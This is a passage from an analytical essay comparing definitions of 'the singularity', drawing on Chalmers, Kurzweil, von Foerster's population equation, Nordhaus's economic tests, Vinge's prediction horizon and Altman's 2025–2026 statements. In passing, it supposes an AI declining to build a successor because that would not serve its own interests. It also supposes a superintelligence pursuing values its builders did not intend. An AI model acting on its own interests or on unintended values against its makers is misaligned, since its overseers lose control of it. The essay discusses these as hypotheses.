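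Bottlenecks are a further difficulty for this view. If nine-tenths of a process can become arbitrarily fast and the remaining tenth can't change, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Chip factories, mines and power stations all take time to build, and transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. Yudkowsky would answer that an intelligent agent looks for ways around obstacles, whereas uranium in a reactor doesn't push the control rods back out. An agent can get around many obstacles, but not a law of physics. A tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of AI progress into a year, which would alarm almost everybody even though it is too slow for an explosion in days.

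Thorstad is most persuasive on Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had pointed out that the difference between Turing and an average human is relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average human designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that it confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and designed no computers. Chalmers wrote in 2012 that his argument may depend largely on the thesis, and he regretted that none of the twenty-six commentaries on his paper had focused on it.

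He also argued that even if intelligence could rise little further, greater speed and numbers might have much of the same effect. He imagined a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. This fallback argument is fairly strong against anyone who expects life to go on as usual, but it doesn't support an intelligence explosion, because Chalmers had stipulated that greater speed alone does not count as greater intelligence.

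Thorstad's objections target growth over many orders of magnitude. He accepts that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. Such research might be enough to produce a machine slightly more intelligent than the best human, so someone could accept all his arguments and still expect a singularity under the narrow definition.

### Three feedback loops

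Good and Chalmers wrote about machines that design machines, but they said little about which part of the work the machines would take over. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and training techniques used to produce the next AI. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research that makes chips better. In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips, which includes mining the materials and building and running the factories.

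They expect AI to take over the loops in that order, because software is entirely virtual, AI companies can generate their own training data for it, and robotics has been relatively slow to progress. The loops should also add up, with earlier ones still running as later ones start. That gives three types of explosion:

| Type of explosion | Work that AI does | Main delays | Chance of acceleration | Room to grow |
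|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Months to train a new model | About 50% | 12 factors of ten |
| AI technology | AI research and chip research | Many months to produce new chips | About 75% | 18 factors of ten |
| Full stack | All of the above and chip production | Years to build factories | About 90% | 23 factors of ten |

Davidson and colleagues measure the room to grow in effective compute, and they stress that all these figures are very rough. In estimating the chances, they also assume that regulation, conflict and other human obstacles don't get in the way, much as Chalmers set his defeaters aside. The full-stack type would start the most slowly but is the most likely to accelerate, because if robots can build everything needed to make more robots, doubling their number doubles their output for as long as raw materials last.

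Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor to show that how much each step of a chain reaction yields is separate from how long the step takes. In Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled in strength every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons came late. If the neutrons released immediately had sustained the same ratio on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Davidson and colleagues consider Bostrom's "fast takeoff" in minutes, hours or days very unlikely, because training a leading AI model takes about three months and computing power is limited. They added in March 2025 that the latest language models were arguably already human-level by the standards of that older discussion, and that no superintelligence had followed.

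Davidson and colleagues' scenarios don't all have a single turning point. In their "bumpy" scenario, software rapidly improves about a thousandfold and then slows, and later growth in chips and factories starts slowly before becoming extremely fast. People who define the singularity as an intelligence explosion would have to decide whether this was one singularity with a pause or two singularities. Davidson and colleagues set no threshold for how fast an explosion must be, because they think any figure would be fairly arbitrary. They even allow for an explosion that Thorstad would not count, in which replacing human researchers with AI makes progress much faster but progress then stays at the new pace.

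### Where the two definitions part

Suppose engineers build a machine 10% more intelligent than the most intelligent human. It designs a successor 5% more intelligent than itself, which designs one 2.5% more intelligent again, and the gain keeps halving. Chalmers used these percentages to illustrate diminishing returns. The improvements never stop, but together they approach a limit only about 21% above the most intelligent human. These gains never amount to an intelligence explosion, so on this view the singularity never happens, even though it happened under the narrow definition when the engineers switched on the first machine.

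A lack of motivation would have the same effect as diminishing returns. The first AI+ might be able to design a better system but decline to do so, because its makers didn't give it that goal or because it judged that a successor would not serve its interests. Yudkowsky describes another possibility, the "intelligence fizzle", in which engineers can build an AI as able as John von Neumann, but millions of copies accomplish only logarithmically more than one. Humans remain cheaper to produce, and life continues mostly as before. If that AI were slightly more intelligent than any human who has ever lived, it would satisfy the narrow definition even though life had changed little.

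The reverse case begins below the human level. Chalmers pointed out that a system far less intelligent than a human could start the process if it could improve itself, though he wasn't sure any such system would exist. Such a program might start with a hundredth of human ability, on some agreed scale, and double its ability every month by rewriting itself. After six months it would reach 64 hundredths, then stall because it had exhausted what software can do on the available chips. This would be rapid recursive self-improvement, and it might count as an intelligence explosion under Davidson and colleagues' open-ended usage. It would not be a singularity under the narrow definition, because no mind would have surpassed the human level. Chalmers would not count it as one either, since he requires the explosion to reach superintelligence.

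People might also build superintelligence by improving AI themselves, one version after another, without AI recursively improving itself. According to the introductory site AISafety.info, a hard takeoff doesn't require recursive self-improvement, and Yudkowsky now thinks ordinary work by human researchers may produce large enough leaps in capability to cause one first. That would be a singularity under the narrow definition, and perhaps a very sudden one, but not the intelligence explosion Good described.

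Runaway growth need not involve better minds. Robin Hanson has modelled an economy in which computers run copies of scanned human brains and owners can add workers by adding machines. He concluded that the world economy would double roughly every few months. Yudkowsky observes that Hanson's model includes no agent smarter than an existing human and does not cover whether such an agent could invent a smarter one. He therefore distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a general speed-up in technology or the economy. In 2013 he complained that people often call such a speed-up a "Singularity" too.

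## The view that it is accelerating growth

Another group of writers uses "the singularity" to mean the general speed-up that Yudkowsky wanted to keep separate. They define it by how fast technology, the population or the economy grows.

### Kurzweil's definition

Ray Kurzweil made this version famous. In "The Six Epochs", the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he described the singularity as a future period in which technology will change so quickly, and affect people so deeply, that it will permanently alter human life.

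Kurzweil based this on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. According to this law, evolution inherently speeds up, and technology continues what biology began. Each stage supplies the tools for the next, and success attracts money. The computer industry of the 1940s was a handful of projects, but by 2005 it took in more than a trillion dollars a year and could spend far more on research. He estimated that the power of information technology was doubling about every year, and that the rate of "paradigm shift", or fundamental technical change, was doubling every decade.

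He concluded that the twenty-first century would contain roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the pace of 2000. The total is about 20,000 if each whole decade is counted at the pace reached at its end, and about 14,800 if the pace rises smoothly. The bigger problem is the unit, because nobody knows how to measure a "year of progress" across medicine, transport and computing together.

Kurzweil has better evidence from single technologies. In 1990, biochemists had just spent a year reading one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and sceptics doubted that anyone could read the rest in fifteen years. If the amount read each year keeps doubling, the whole genome takes a little over thirteen years, and the Human Genome Project did finish in 2003. But other fields moved more slowly. At a conference in 2003, the biologist James Watson predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people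 eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied that such drugs would take five to ten years, but none was on sale by 2015.

His chart of milestones is also weaker evidence than it looks. It plots the gap between each great event and the next against how long ago the event happened, on logarithmic scales, and the points fall close to a straight line. Kurzweil gives the gap from the origin of life to cells as two billion years, and from the personal computer to the World Wide Web as fourteen years. Each gap is roughly half the time between the earlier event and 2005, the year the book came out. If every gap is half the time remaining, infinitely many milestones must occur before 2005, which Kurzweil obviously didn't mean. The pattern more likely arises because people who list important events include more of the recent ones. He combined fifteen lists to show that the pattern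 didn't depend on his own choices, but modern compilers probably share this bias.

Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045. He made the first prediction as early as 1999 and returned to it in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (Kurzweil, 2024). In his 2005 book, he expected computers to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation, by the end of the 2020s. He also forecast that the non-biological intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time of writing.

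The 2024 book keeps both dates, as a review on JD Supra notes. It gives more weight to the merger of brains and computers, which the 2005 chapter presented as one of the singularity's "many faces". Kurzweil predicts, in a passage quoted by Daniel S. Smith, that minds freed from the skull will expand their intelligence "millions-fold", and calls this "the core of my definition". The Cato Institute's review also treats the link between the human neocortex and cloud computing as central to the definition. Kurzweil had already paired rapid change with combined brain power in The Futurist's *Reinventing humanity* (2006).

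Even Kurzweil defines the singularity by more than speed. He dates it to 2045 because he expects a very large expansion of intelligence by then, which makes his date hard to compare with anyone else's. According to his publisher's summary, he expects AI to exceed human intelligence by the end of this decade and to become superintelligent during the 2030s. On that timetable, the singularity in Vinge's sense would come as much as fifteen years before 2045.

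### Why an exponential curve has no special date

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes Kurzweil as treating an exponential trend as proof that the singularity is inevitable and coming soon. But no point on an exponential trend differs in kind from any other.

A quantity that doubles every year grows 1,024-fold every ten years, so graphs of any two decades look the same apart from the axis labels. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", where the trend becomes noticeable and then explosive. Where the knee appears depends on the scale of the chart, so a chart drawn in 1985 could have put it in 1985.

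Kurzweil acknowledges that his curve never becomes infinite. He wrote that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture", and that the growth will look like a break only from our present, limited point of view. He also argued that the growth rate of information technology is itself growing exponentially. This is faster than ordinary exponential growth, but the quantity is still finite on every date, as it is when the doubling time halves every decade. The curve becomes infinite by a fixed date only if the doubling time halves with every doubling, or shrinks in some similar way.

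Kurzweil's parable of the lily pads shows how one date can stand out in steady exponential growth. The pads on a lake double every few days. The owner goes on holiday when they cover less than 1% of the water, and seven doublings later they have covered the lake and killed his fish. The pads were doubling at the same rate on the last day as they had for months, and that day mattered only because the lake has a fixed size. An exponential trend in technology also needs something outside the curve to make one date stand out, and for Kurzweil that is the capacity of the unenhanced human mind. He wrote that the changes would appear to rupture history from "the perspective of unenhanced biological humanity".

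### The population curve that became infinite in November 2026

Some curves do approach infinity at a particular date. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published one in *Science*. They calculated that the world's population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

In the simplest model of a population, each member adds the same number of offspring per year on average, so growth is exponential. Biologists usually add that crowding slows growth, because animals compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues proposed that people are different. People communicate and can therefore join forces against nature, so a larger population might raise the growth rate. They assumed that the rate rises as a power of the population, fitted the resulting curve to 24 historical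 estimates, and obtained

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The formula has a finite-time singularity at 2026.87. Because the exponent is so close to one, the growth rate is almost proportional to the population, which is nearly the p = 2 case of the growth equation for intelligence. Each doubling takes about half the time left before the final date. The curve missed the historical estimates by about 7% on average, a good fit for figures that span a hundred generations.

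The exact day was partly a joke. The margin of error was five and a half years either way. According to a report from *Science* reposted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), von Foerster looked near the middle of that range for a suitable date and found a Friday the thirteenth, which was also his birthday.

The formula's values for the start of each year can be set beside the mid-year United Nations figures in Infoplease's *Total Population of the World by Decade, 1950-2050*:

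| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

The historian Alan MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), writes that the predictions appeared remarkably accurate until about 1993. The agreement was partly luck. Growth peaked in 1963 at over 2% a year, according to Ortiz-Ospina's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (2026), and was below 1% by 2020. But the population had started above the curve and was growing faster than the formula required, so the curve took thirty years to catch up. The failure is visible sooner in the growth rates, since the formula predicted 27% growth in the 1980s and the population grew by 18.5%.

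Demographers objected at once that a population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that by the end of 2025 the formula required the population to double every six months. The formula also fails when run backwards, since it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

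Von Foerster probably didn't expect the infinity either. Luis Rocha, a complexity scientist who knew him, recalls in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that von Foerster meant the model as a tongue-in-cheek warning that people should do something about population growth. The 1960 paper proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half. MacEachern notes that the global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, and it fell without any worldwide control of the kind the paper proposed.

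The economist Javier Birchenall, in a commentary for *Science* in October 2026, called the equation's failure a cautionary tale about "extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". The essayist Scott Alexander's *1960* (2019) argues that the failure came from a broken feedback loop. For most of history, better technology supported more people, and more people produced more technology. The loop broke when population growth slowed in the 1960s. The machines of the Industrial Revolution had partly made up for slower population growth, but better technology no longer produced more researchers as readily. Alexander thought AI might restart the loop, and with it accelerating growth, by turning money directly into researchers.

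### Reading the same history in other ways

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, fitted curves to population and to economic and financial indices. They found that both were consistent with a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. In their model, population, capital and technology feed one another, which can produce an explosion even if none of them would explode alone. They interpreted the date as a transition to "a qualitatively new behaviour", smoothed by the limits of a finite world, rather than a point at which population or wealth would become infinite. They thought humanity might already have entered this transition.

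This is a sensible reading of an equation that becomes infinite, similar to that of physicists who take a singularity to mean that a theory has broken down. It is also very hard to refute, because a boom or a long slowdown could equally count as the new behaviour, and population growth had already been slowing for almost forty years when the paper appeared.

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson instead fitted the history of world output with three modes of exponential growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each mode, and each mode grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson thought this weakly suggested that a new mode might begin within a century, with the economy doubling in days instead of years.

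In Hanson's scheme, a singularity is a change from one growth mode to the next. This definition doesn't require anything to become infinite, but it also makes the rise of farming and the Industrial Revolution singularities. The evidence about the next change is weak, as Hanson acknowledges, because it comes from only two earlier changes and because estimates of world output for the hunting period are largely guesswork.

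### What economists would have to observe

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguished two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but output remains finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite by a fixed date.

Type I can follow if machines do all the work of producing goods while technology keeps improving at a steady rate. Each machine then produces more every year, including more machines, and production isn't limited by a shortage of workers. Type II can follow if machines also do all the research, because more machines then produce better technology, which in turn produces more machines. The difference would matter little to people living through Type I, but only Type II is a finite-time singularity.

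Aghion and his colleagues also explained how bottlenecks might keep growth at ordinary rates despite extensive automation. A country that could make cars for nothing would still have to pay for everything that machines couldn't do.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a set of tests for whether a singularity is approaching. He defined it as a boundary after which economic growth accelerates sharply, as computing and AI bring an ever faster stream of improvements. His central question was how easily information technology can replace conventional inputs such as labour, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above one, producers can replace workers with machines easily enough for output to keep growing without more workers, but if it is below one, the supply of workers eventually limits growth.

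A small calculation shows how much depends on this number. Suppose that machines earn 30% of all income at first, and that the number of workers never changes. Let X be the amount of effective machinery, counting improvements in quality, and let both X and output Y start at 1. With an elasticity of 1.25, the value in Nordhaus's standard simulation, a common formula for output is

Y = (0.3 X^0.2 + 0.7)⁵

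If effective machinery increases a millionfold, output rises about 4,800-fold. Workers' share of income falls from 70% to 13%, but their wages rise almost 900-fold. With an elasticity of 0.8, the corresponding formula is Y = (0.3 X^−0.25 + 0.7)^−4, and the same millionfold increase raises output less than fourfold. Output could never rise much above four times its starting level, no matter how many machines were added.

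In Nordhaus's simulation, machinery improves by 10% a year and the rate of innovation never changes. Economic growth accelerates anyway, because machines gradually take over more of the economy. Signs of an approaching singularity should therefore appear in national statistics long before output becomes enormous. Productivity should grow faster and faster, and the share of income going to owners of capital should climb towards 100%.

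Nordhaus drew up six such predictions. Hanson reported in *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, that the best estimates for four of the six had the opposite sign to the prediction. Productivity growth, for instance, had been slowing. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post on the later version of the paper, summarises the paper's conclusion as no singularity before 2100.

Nordhaus published the final version of his paper in 2021, before AI agents could do long software tasks or much of the work of AI research. Statistics on productivity and income shares also change slowly. A company can automate a job in a month, but the effect on national output may take years to show. The tests are therefore good evidence that information technology up to the 2010s was not bringing an economic singularity, but much weaker evidence about the effects of AI in 2026.

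### A measurable effect without a cause

The best argument for defining the singularity by growth is that people can check it against data. Governments count people and estimate output every year, while general intelligence has no agreed unit. Von Foerster's curve was wrong, and a table of world population shows by how much. Nordhaus's tests could also have given the opposite result. A definition based on growth concerns changes that would affect everyone, and it doesn't require deciding whether a machine really understands something or where a person ends and a computer begins.

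A definition based on growth has to specify the right quantity to measure. Since 1963, population growth has slowed while computers have become enormously faster, so whether the pace of change has risen depends on which of the two is measured. The definition also needs a threshold. A doubling of the economy's growth rate would be remarkable, but few people would call it a singularity, and the data don't show where to draw the line.

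The larger problem is that these definitions describe an effect but not its cause. An economy might suddenly start doubling every year because of superintelligence, or because robots of ordinary ability had learned to build more robots. People would need to prepare for the two in very different ways. Conversely, Vinge would count a smarter-than-human mind that never left its laboratory as a singularity, but an economist who looked only at output would miss it.

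Von Foerster's equation shows the risk of extrapolating a curve without knowing enough about its cause. The equation fitted two thousand years of population estimates, and nobody could have told from them that it was about to fail. Predicting that would have required knowing why parents have the number of children they do, and how that might change as they became richer and more of their children survived.

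Economists have partly answered this objection, since Aghion and his colleagues trace the explosion to machines that take over production and research. Kurzweil also gives a cause when he asks whether progress can speed up forever. He accepts that unenhanced humans will eventually be unable to think fast enough to keep up. For progress to keep accelerating after that, he imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times as intelligent as today's and thinking a thousand times as fast. His acceleration therefore depends on smarter-than-human minds, which Vinge had used to define the singularity.

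## The view that it is the limit of prediction

Kurzweil extends past trends to predict what will happen and when. Other writers define the singularity as the point beyond which people today can't predict what will happen. The two views conflict because, as Yudkowsky pointed out, anyone who uses Moore's law to describe 2099, long after they expect smarter-than-human AI, assumes that people can predict events beyond the supposed limit.

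On a mailing list in 1997, Dan Clemmensen defined the singularity as "the point in the future past which prediction becomes meaningless" and believed he was using the word as Vinge did. A draft book chapter, *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2*, also traces this meaning to Vinge's 1993 essay.

### The wall in front of science fiction

Vinge came across the problem as a novelist. In his collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, he recalled trying a straightforward extrapolation of technology and finding himself "precipitated over an abyss". He thought writers had this trouble whenever they considered the creation of intelligences greater than our own.

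By 1993, Vinge saw the same thing happening to other "hard" science fiction writers, who try to write specific stories about what technology may do. More and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their wildest fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future. Even an interplanetary empire seemed to belong to a time after humans. He expected other creative people to face the same difficulty, and he had heard comic-book writers worry about how to create spectacular effects once everyday technology could produce anything visible.

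A novelist's difficulty is weak evidence about what forecasters can do, because a novel needs characters with motives and conversations, and a forecast may need only one number. Someone might correctly predict who will win a war without being able to write a convincing scene in the victor's headquarters. Vinge's remark to the magazine Reason that events after the singularity would be "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm" is also more about imagination than prediction.

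### Predicting a stronger chess player

Yudkowsky set out a more rigorous argument when he described the Event Horizon school, although he did not endorse it. If you could always predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. Since you can't play that well, you can't always predict its moves. In the same way, the argument goes, nobody could foresee the actions of a superhuman intelligence without matching its abilities, so the future after its creation is "absolutely unpredictable".

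The part about moves is sound, with small qualifications. A weak player can predict some of Deep Blue's moves, for example when only one is legal. Anyone with a copy of a chess program can also run it to see its next move, but then the copy works out the move. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work, therefore limits the claim to predictions people make without a machine's help.

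If we can't predict a smarter mind's actions, it doesn't follow that we can't predict their outcome. In *Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008), Kasparov plays against a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. His guess for either player's next move would be whatever looked best to him, so he would guess the same for both. He can still express his belief that Kasparov is better by giving a high probability to final positions in which Kasparov has won.

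If an onlooker can guess each of a chess program's moves correctly one time in four, the chance of guessing forty moves in a row is about one in a trillion trillion. The onlooker may still be 99% sure that the program will beat a novice. According to Arbital, people become more certain of the result and less certain of the next move as the program improves. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes some of the chess program AlphaZero's moves as beyond the comprehension of the world's smartest people. Its author would still bet a lifetime's savings that AlphaZero would win a hundred games before all the world's grandmasters, working together, won one.

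Unpredictable moves alone are not a sign of intelligence. A reader of another of Yudkowsky's essays, *Expected Creative Surprises*, noted that nobody can predict the moves of an opponent who plays at random, but everybody expects to beat one. The discussion there also considers a machine that picks its moves at random, using the probabilities a weak player would assign to Kasparov's options. The weak player would find the machine's moves as hard to predict as Kasparov's. But the machine would sometimes make dreadful moves that Kasparov never would, so the weak player should expect Kasparov to beat it.

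People can predict the result because they know what a chess player is trying to do and how good the player is at doing it. Yudkowsky compares this to riding to the airport with a friend who is driving through a city the passenger doesn't know. The passenger can't predict any of the turns but is confident of reaching the airport, because the friend wants to get there and knows the way. If the passenger had no idea where the driver wanted to go, knowing how skilled the driver was would hardly help the passenger predict where the car would end up.

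People can easily misjudge a stronger player's goals. According to a commentary published by the Future of Life Institute, experts at the board game Go expected a strong player to build up visible territory early. But the program AlphaGo was designed only to win, and professionals mistook some of its good moves for errors.

Chess also has fixed limits. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. A superhuman mind acting in the wider world might use methods that nobody had thought to rule out. The chess example therefore refutes the claim that such a mind would be completely unpredictable, but it supports only the weak prediction that the mind will probably get what it wants, which is useful only if people know what that is.

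### Insects, physics and goals

For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) invited thirty-four people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them before the open discussion on the Extropians list. Vinge noticed that the commenters objected most often to his claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

During the open discussion, Hal Finney took up the analogy that posthumans will be to us as we are to insects. Insects probably don't understand anything, so he asked whether the model of the world built into their behaviour predicts what humans do in as much detail as they need. A butterfly avoids people as it avoids other large animals, and since some people do try to catch butterflies, its model is right about the human behaviour that matters to it. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have long lived successfully alongside people. Finney concluded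 that humans might likewise make some simple predictions about how posthumans will behave, without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

This is a good answer to the claim that nothing is predictable, but it is not very reassuring. Natural selection shaped insects' instincts over very many generations, in a world that always contained large animals. People would have no such history when they met the first superhuman mind. Instincts also fail when humans do something new, as cockroaches' instincts did against the first insecticide.

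Robin Hanson rejected the analogy with animals. He thought goldfish fail to understand us because they can't grasp abstractions, whereas humans can, and so could understand a great deal about unfamiliar minds if someone explained it. He thought the future was obscured only by the usual "fog of possibilities", not by a wall. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured strong unknowability, but he had come to find a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. On that view, the conscious part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a human mind but draw on a vast amount of unconscious work, making the superhuman much like a person with extraordinarily good intuition.

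The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that useful prediction doesn't require certainty, only a reason to consider some futures more probable than others. Special relativity, for example, makes it very likely that no intelligence, however great, will ever send signals faster than light. People can also discover new limits without new physics. In 1982, two groups of researchers proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, and their proofs used only elementary facts that physicists had known since the 1920s.

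Nick Bostrom went further in "Singularity and Predictability", his comment for the collection. He predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences competed, he expected economic theory to predict some of their behaviour. He also argued that people would create the first superintelligence and could therefore influence its values. He thought there were probably only a few values that influential people might plausibly give it, and that a particular state of the world would best satisfy each one. The future would then follow one of a small number of "tracks".

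Bostrom's argument provides the goal a forecaster needs only if the builders succeed in giving the machine the values they intend. He acknowledged that a serious mistake could give it different values. He also accepted that people who knew its values might be unable to work out what the best possible world by those values would look like, or to imagine living in it.

His other objection was that if people could know nothing about the world after the singularity, they would have no practical reason to try to make it turn out well, because they could not tell which actions would help. He thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition, since it tended to create "a mental block". Hanson had the same worry, and asked Vinge to rebuke fans who scolded others for trying to analyse what would come afterwards. Vinge answered that he enjoyed such speculation,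 and that if the takeoff was soft, it would be "a matter of life and death that we do so".

### Whose predictions count

Bostrom (1997) had already raised a different problem in *Re: Black Goo*, his reply to Clemmensen. He wrote that the definition makes the singularity "observer-moment relative", meaning that whether it happens depends on who is predicting and when. If Bostrom found a way to say something meaningful about the future of intelligence, the singularity would not occur for him, even if change accelerated immensely and computing power exploded. He suggested using "singularity" for those events, whether or not anyone could predict the outcome, and calling the limit of prediction "the horizon".

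In the 1998 discussion, Michael Lorrey and Alexander Chislenko both applied the idea of a prediction limit consistently but disagreed about when the singularity would occur. Lorrey argued that people see further ahead as they become more intelligent, so the singularity is always in the future. Chislenko thought that for most people it had already arrived, because nobody has a good model of the civilisation they live in.

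Defining the observers as present-day people helps with Lorrey's case, since their foresight doesn't improve when their descendants become more intelligent. But "present-day" meant a different time in 1993 than it does in 2026, and an expert can foresee things that most people can't. The definition would have to specify a date, a group of forecasters and the kind of events they must fail to foresee.

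Vinge agreed that "horizon" would be a better word for the change as seen by someone who became greater than human. He still preferred "singularity", partly because a horizon suggests that the same person travels on and sees more. He gave the example of a four-cell embryo becoming a child, a change so large that "horizon" seems the wrong metaphor. This is a fair point about people who are transformed, but it doesn't address Bostrom's case, in which an ordinary observer makes a good forecast.

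### The stock market as a singularity

The computer scientist Nick Szabo, whom Hanson had invited to the 1998 discussion, later criticised the definition on his blog. If the singularity is a point past which we can't predict, he wrote, then the stock market is "an ongoing, rolling singularity", as are most aspects of the weather. He asked what was new about an unpredictable future, since futurists are notoriously bad at predicting it. When a reader replied that people at least have a general idea of what the world will be like, Szabo asked how many people in the 1440s had envisioned a society where most people could read.

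Another reader objected that markets and the weather are more predictable than Szabo implied. Share prices tend to rise over the long run, and people argue about whether the planet will warm by a few degrees, not by a million. This is true, but it doesn't solve the definition's problem. If such broad forecasts make the stock market predictable, then Bostrom's broad forecasts might make a world of superintelligences predictable too. If they don't, Szabo is right that singularities, by this definition, are everywhere.

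### A consequence of greater minds

The best reply to Bostrom and Szabo is that unpredictability counts as a singularity only when it arises because minds greater than ours are shaping the future. The weather doesn't qualify, because no mind produces it. Mass literacy doesn't either, however much it would have surprised people in the 1440s, because the people who brought it about were no more intelligent than those of the 1440s.

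Vinge had linked unpredictability to greater minds since his remarks about the abyss. In his 1998 replies, he wrote that a prediction horizon was "part of what I wanted to convey" with the word "singularity". The second of his two claims there was that superhuman intelligence would make progress less understandable. On this reading, the prediction limit is a consequence of the narrow definition, not a competing definition.

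The stock market is a harder case than the weather, because intelligence is part of what makes it unpredictable. Traders act on whatever they can foresee, and their trades move prices until little is left to exploit. The Future of Life Institute commentary compares AlphaGo's moves with the prices of heavily traded shares, because in both cases even an onlooker who knows that errors occur can't say where they are. In that respect, a market outperforms each person in it. But it does so only at setting prices, so, like a chess program, it isn't a smarter-than-human intelligence.

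The reply therefore answers both objections, because whether a smarter-than-human mind exists doesn't depend on who is making forecasts, and ordinary uncertainty no longer counts. But it no longer defines the singularity as the limit of prediction. A smarter-than-human mind would count as the singularity even if forecasters did as well as before, and a nuclear war that made the next century impossible to foresee wouldn't count. Anyone who, like Clemmensen, wants to define the word by unpredictability itself can't use this reply and still has to explain why the stock market doesn't qualify.

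The claim that greater minds would make the future unpredictable is plausible only in a mild form. The chess example rules out the strong form, but Vinge considered it "still very credible" that a superhuman world would be less knowable than the past. This is reasonable because people who forecast elections, wars or markets can assume that everyone involved has roughly human abilities and motives, and they couldn't if other kinds of mind were making the decisions. Vinge's claim leaves open which forecasts would get worse, and by how much.

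## The view that it is a gradual period that has already begun

Good and Vinge wrote about a future event. Since 2025, the heads of several AI companies have used "the singularity" to mean a period that has already begun.

### Altman's statements

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He noted that people still died of disease and robots weren't walking the streets. He found the approach of superintelligence "much less weird than it seems like it should be" and expected it to stay that way. He thought the singularity "happens bit by bit" because "wonders become routine". For example, people are amazed when AI writes a beautiful paragraph, but they soon wonder when it will write a beautiful novel.

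Altman never defined the word in the essay. He wrote that existing systems were "smarter than people in many ways" and that superintelligence was close, but he didn't claim that anyone had built a smarter-than-human mind. He also called ChatGPT more powerful, "in some big sense", than any human who has ever lived. His reason was that hundreds of millions of people relied on it every day, which is also true of a popular search engine.

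He also forecast that 2026 would probably bring systems that could work out new insights, and he was right. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers, written by an unreleased model, that addressed more than 370 unsolved problems.

By then Altman had gone further. In an episode of the podcast *Relentless* released on 25 July 2026, he said, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). ABC7 News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* also quotes him calling it the moment "we used to talk about at the lunch table". But on a podcast released on 6 December, he agreed with "the SF crowd" that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*).

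Altman placed humanity inside the singularity in July but only on its eve in December, which means it had not yet begun. No single definition makes both statements true if the singularity begins only once, and nobody has suggested that it begins more than once. If the boundary is blurred, one person might reasonably call the same borderline month "in" or "not yet in". But AI kept improving between July and December, so if July was borderline, December should have been more clearly "in".

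The two statements are consistent if the word has two senses. People use "Christmas" for both a season and a day, so they can truthfully say in mid-December that it is Christmas and a week later that it is Christmas Eve. Altman seems to use "singularity" in the same way, so he was not taking back what he had said in July. In the December conversation he also asked, "How are we supposed to live through the singularity?" In the edited translation on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), he adds that the strangest part of living through it so far is how odd his sense of time has become.

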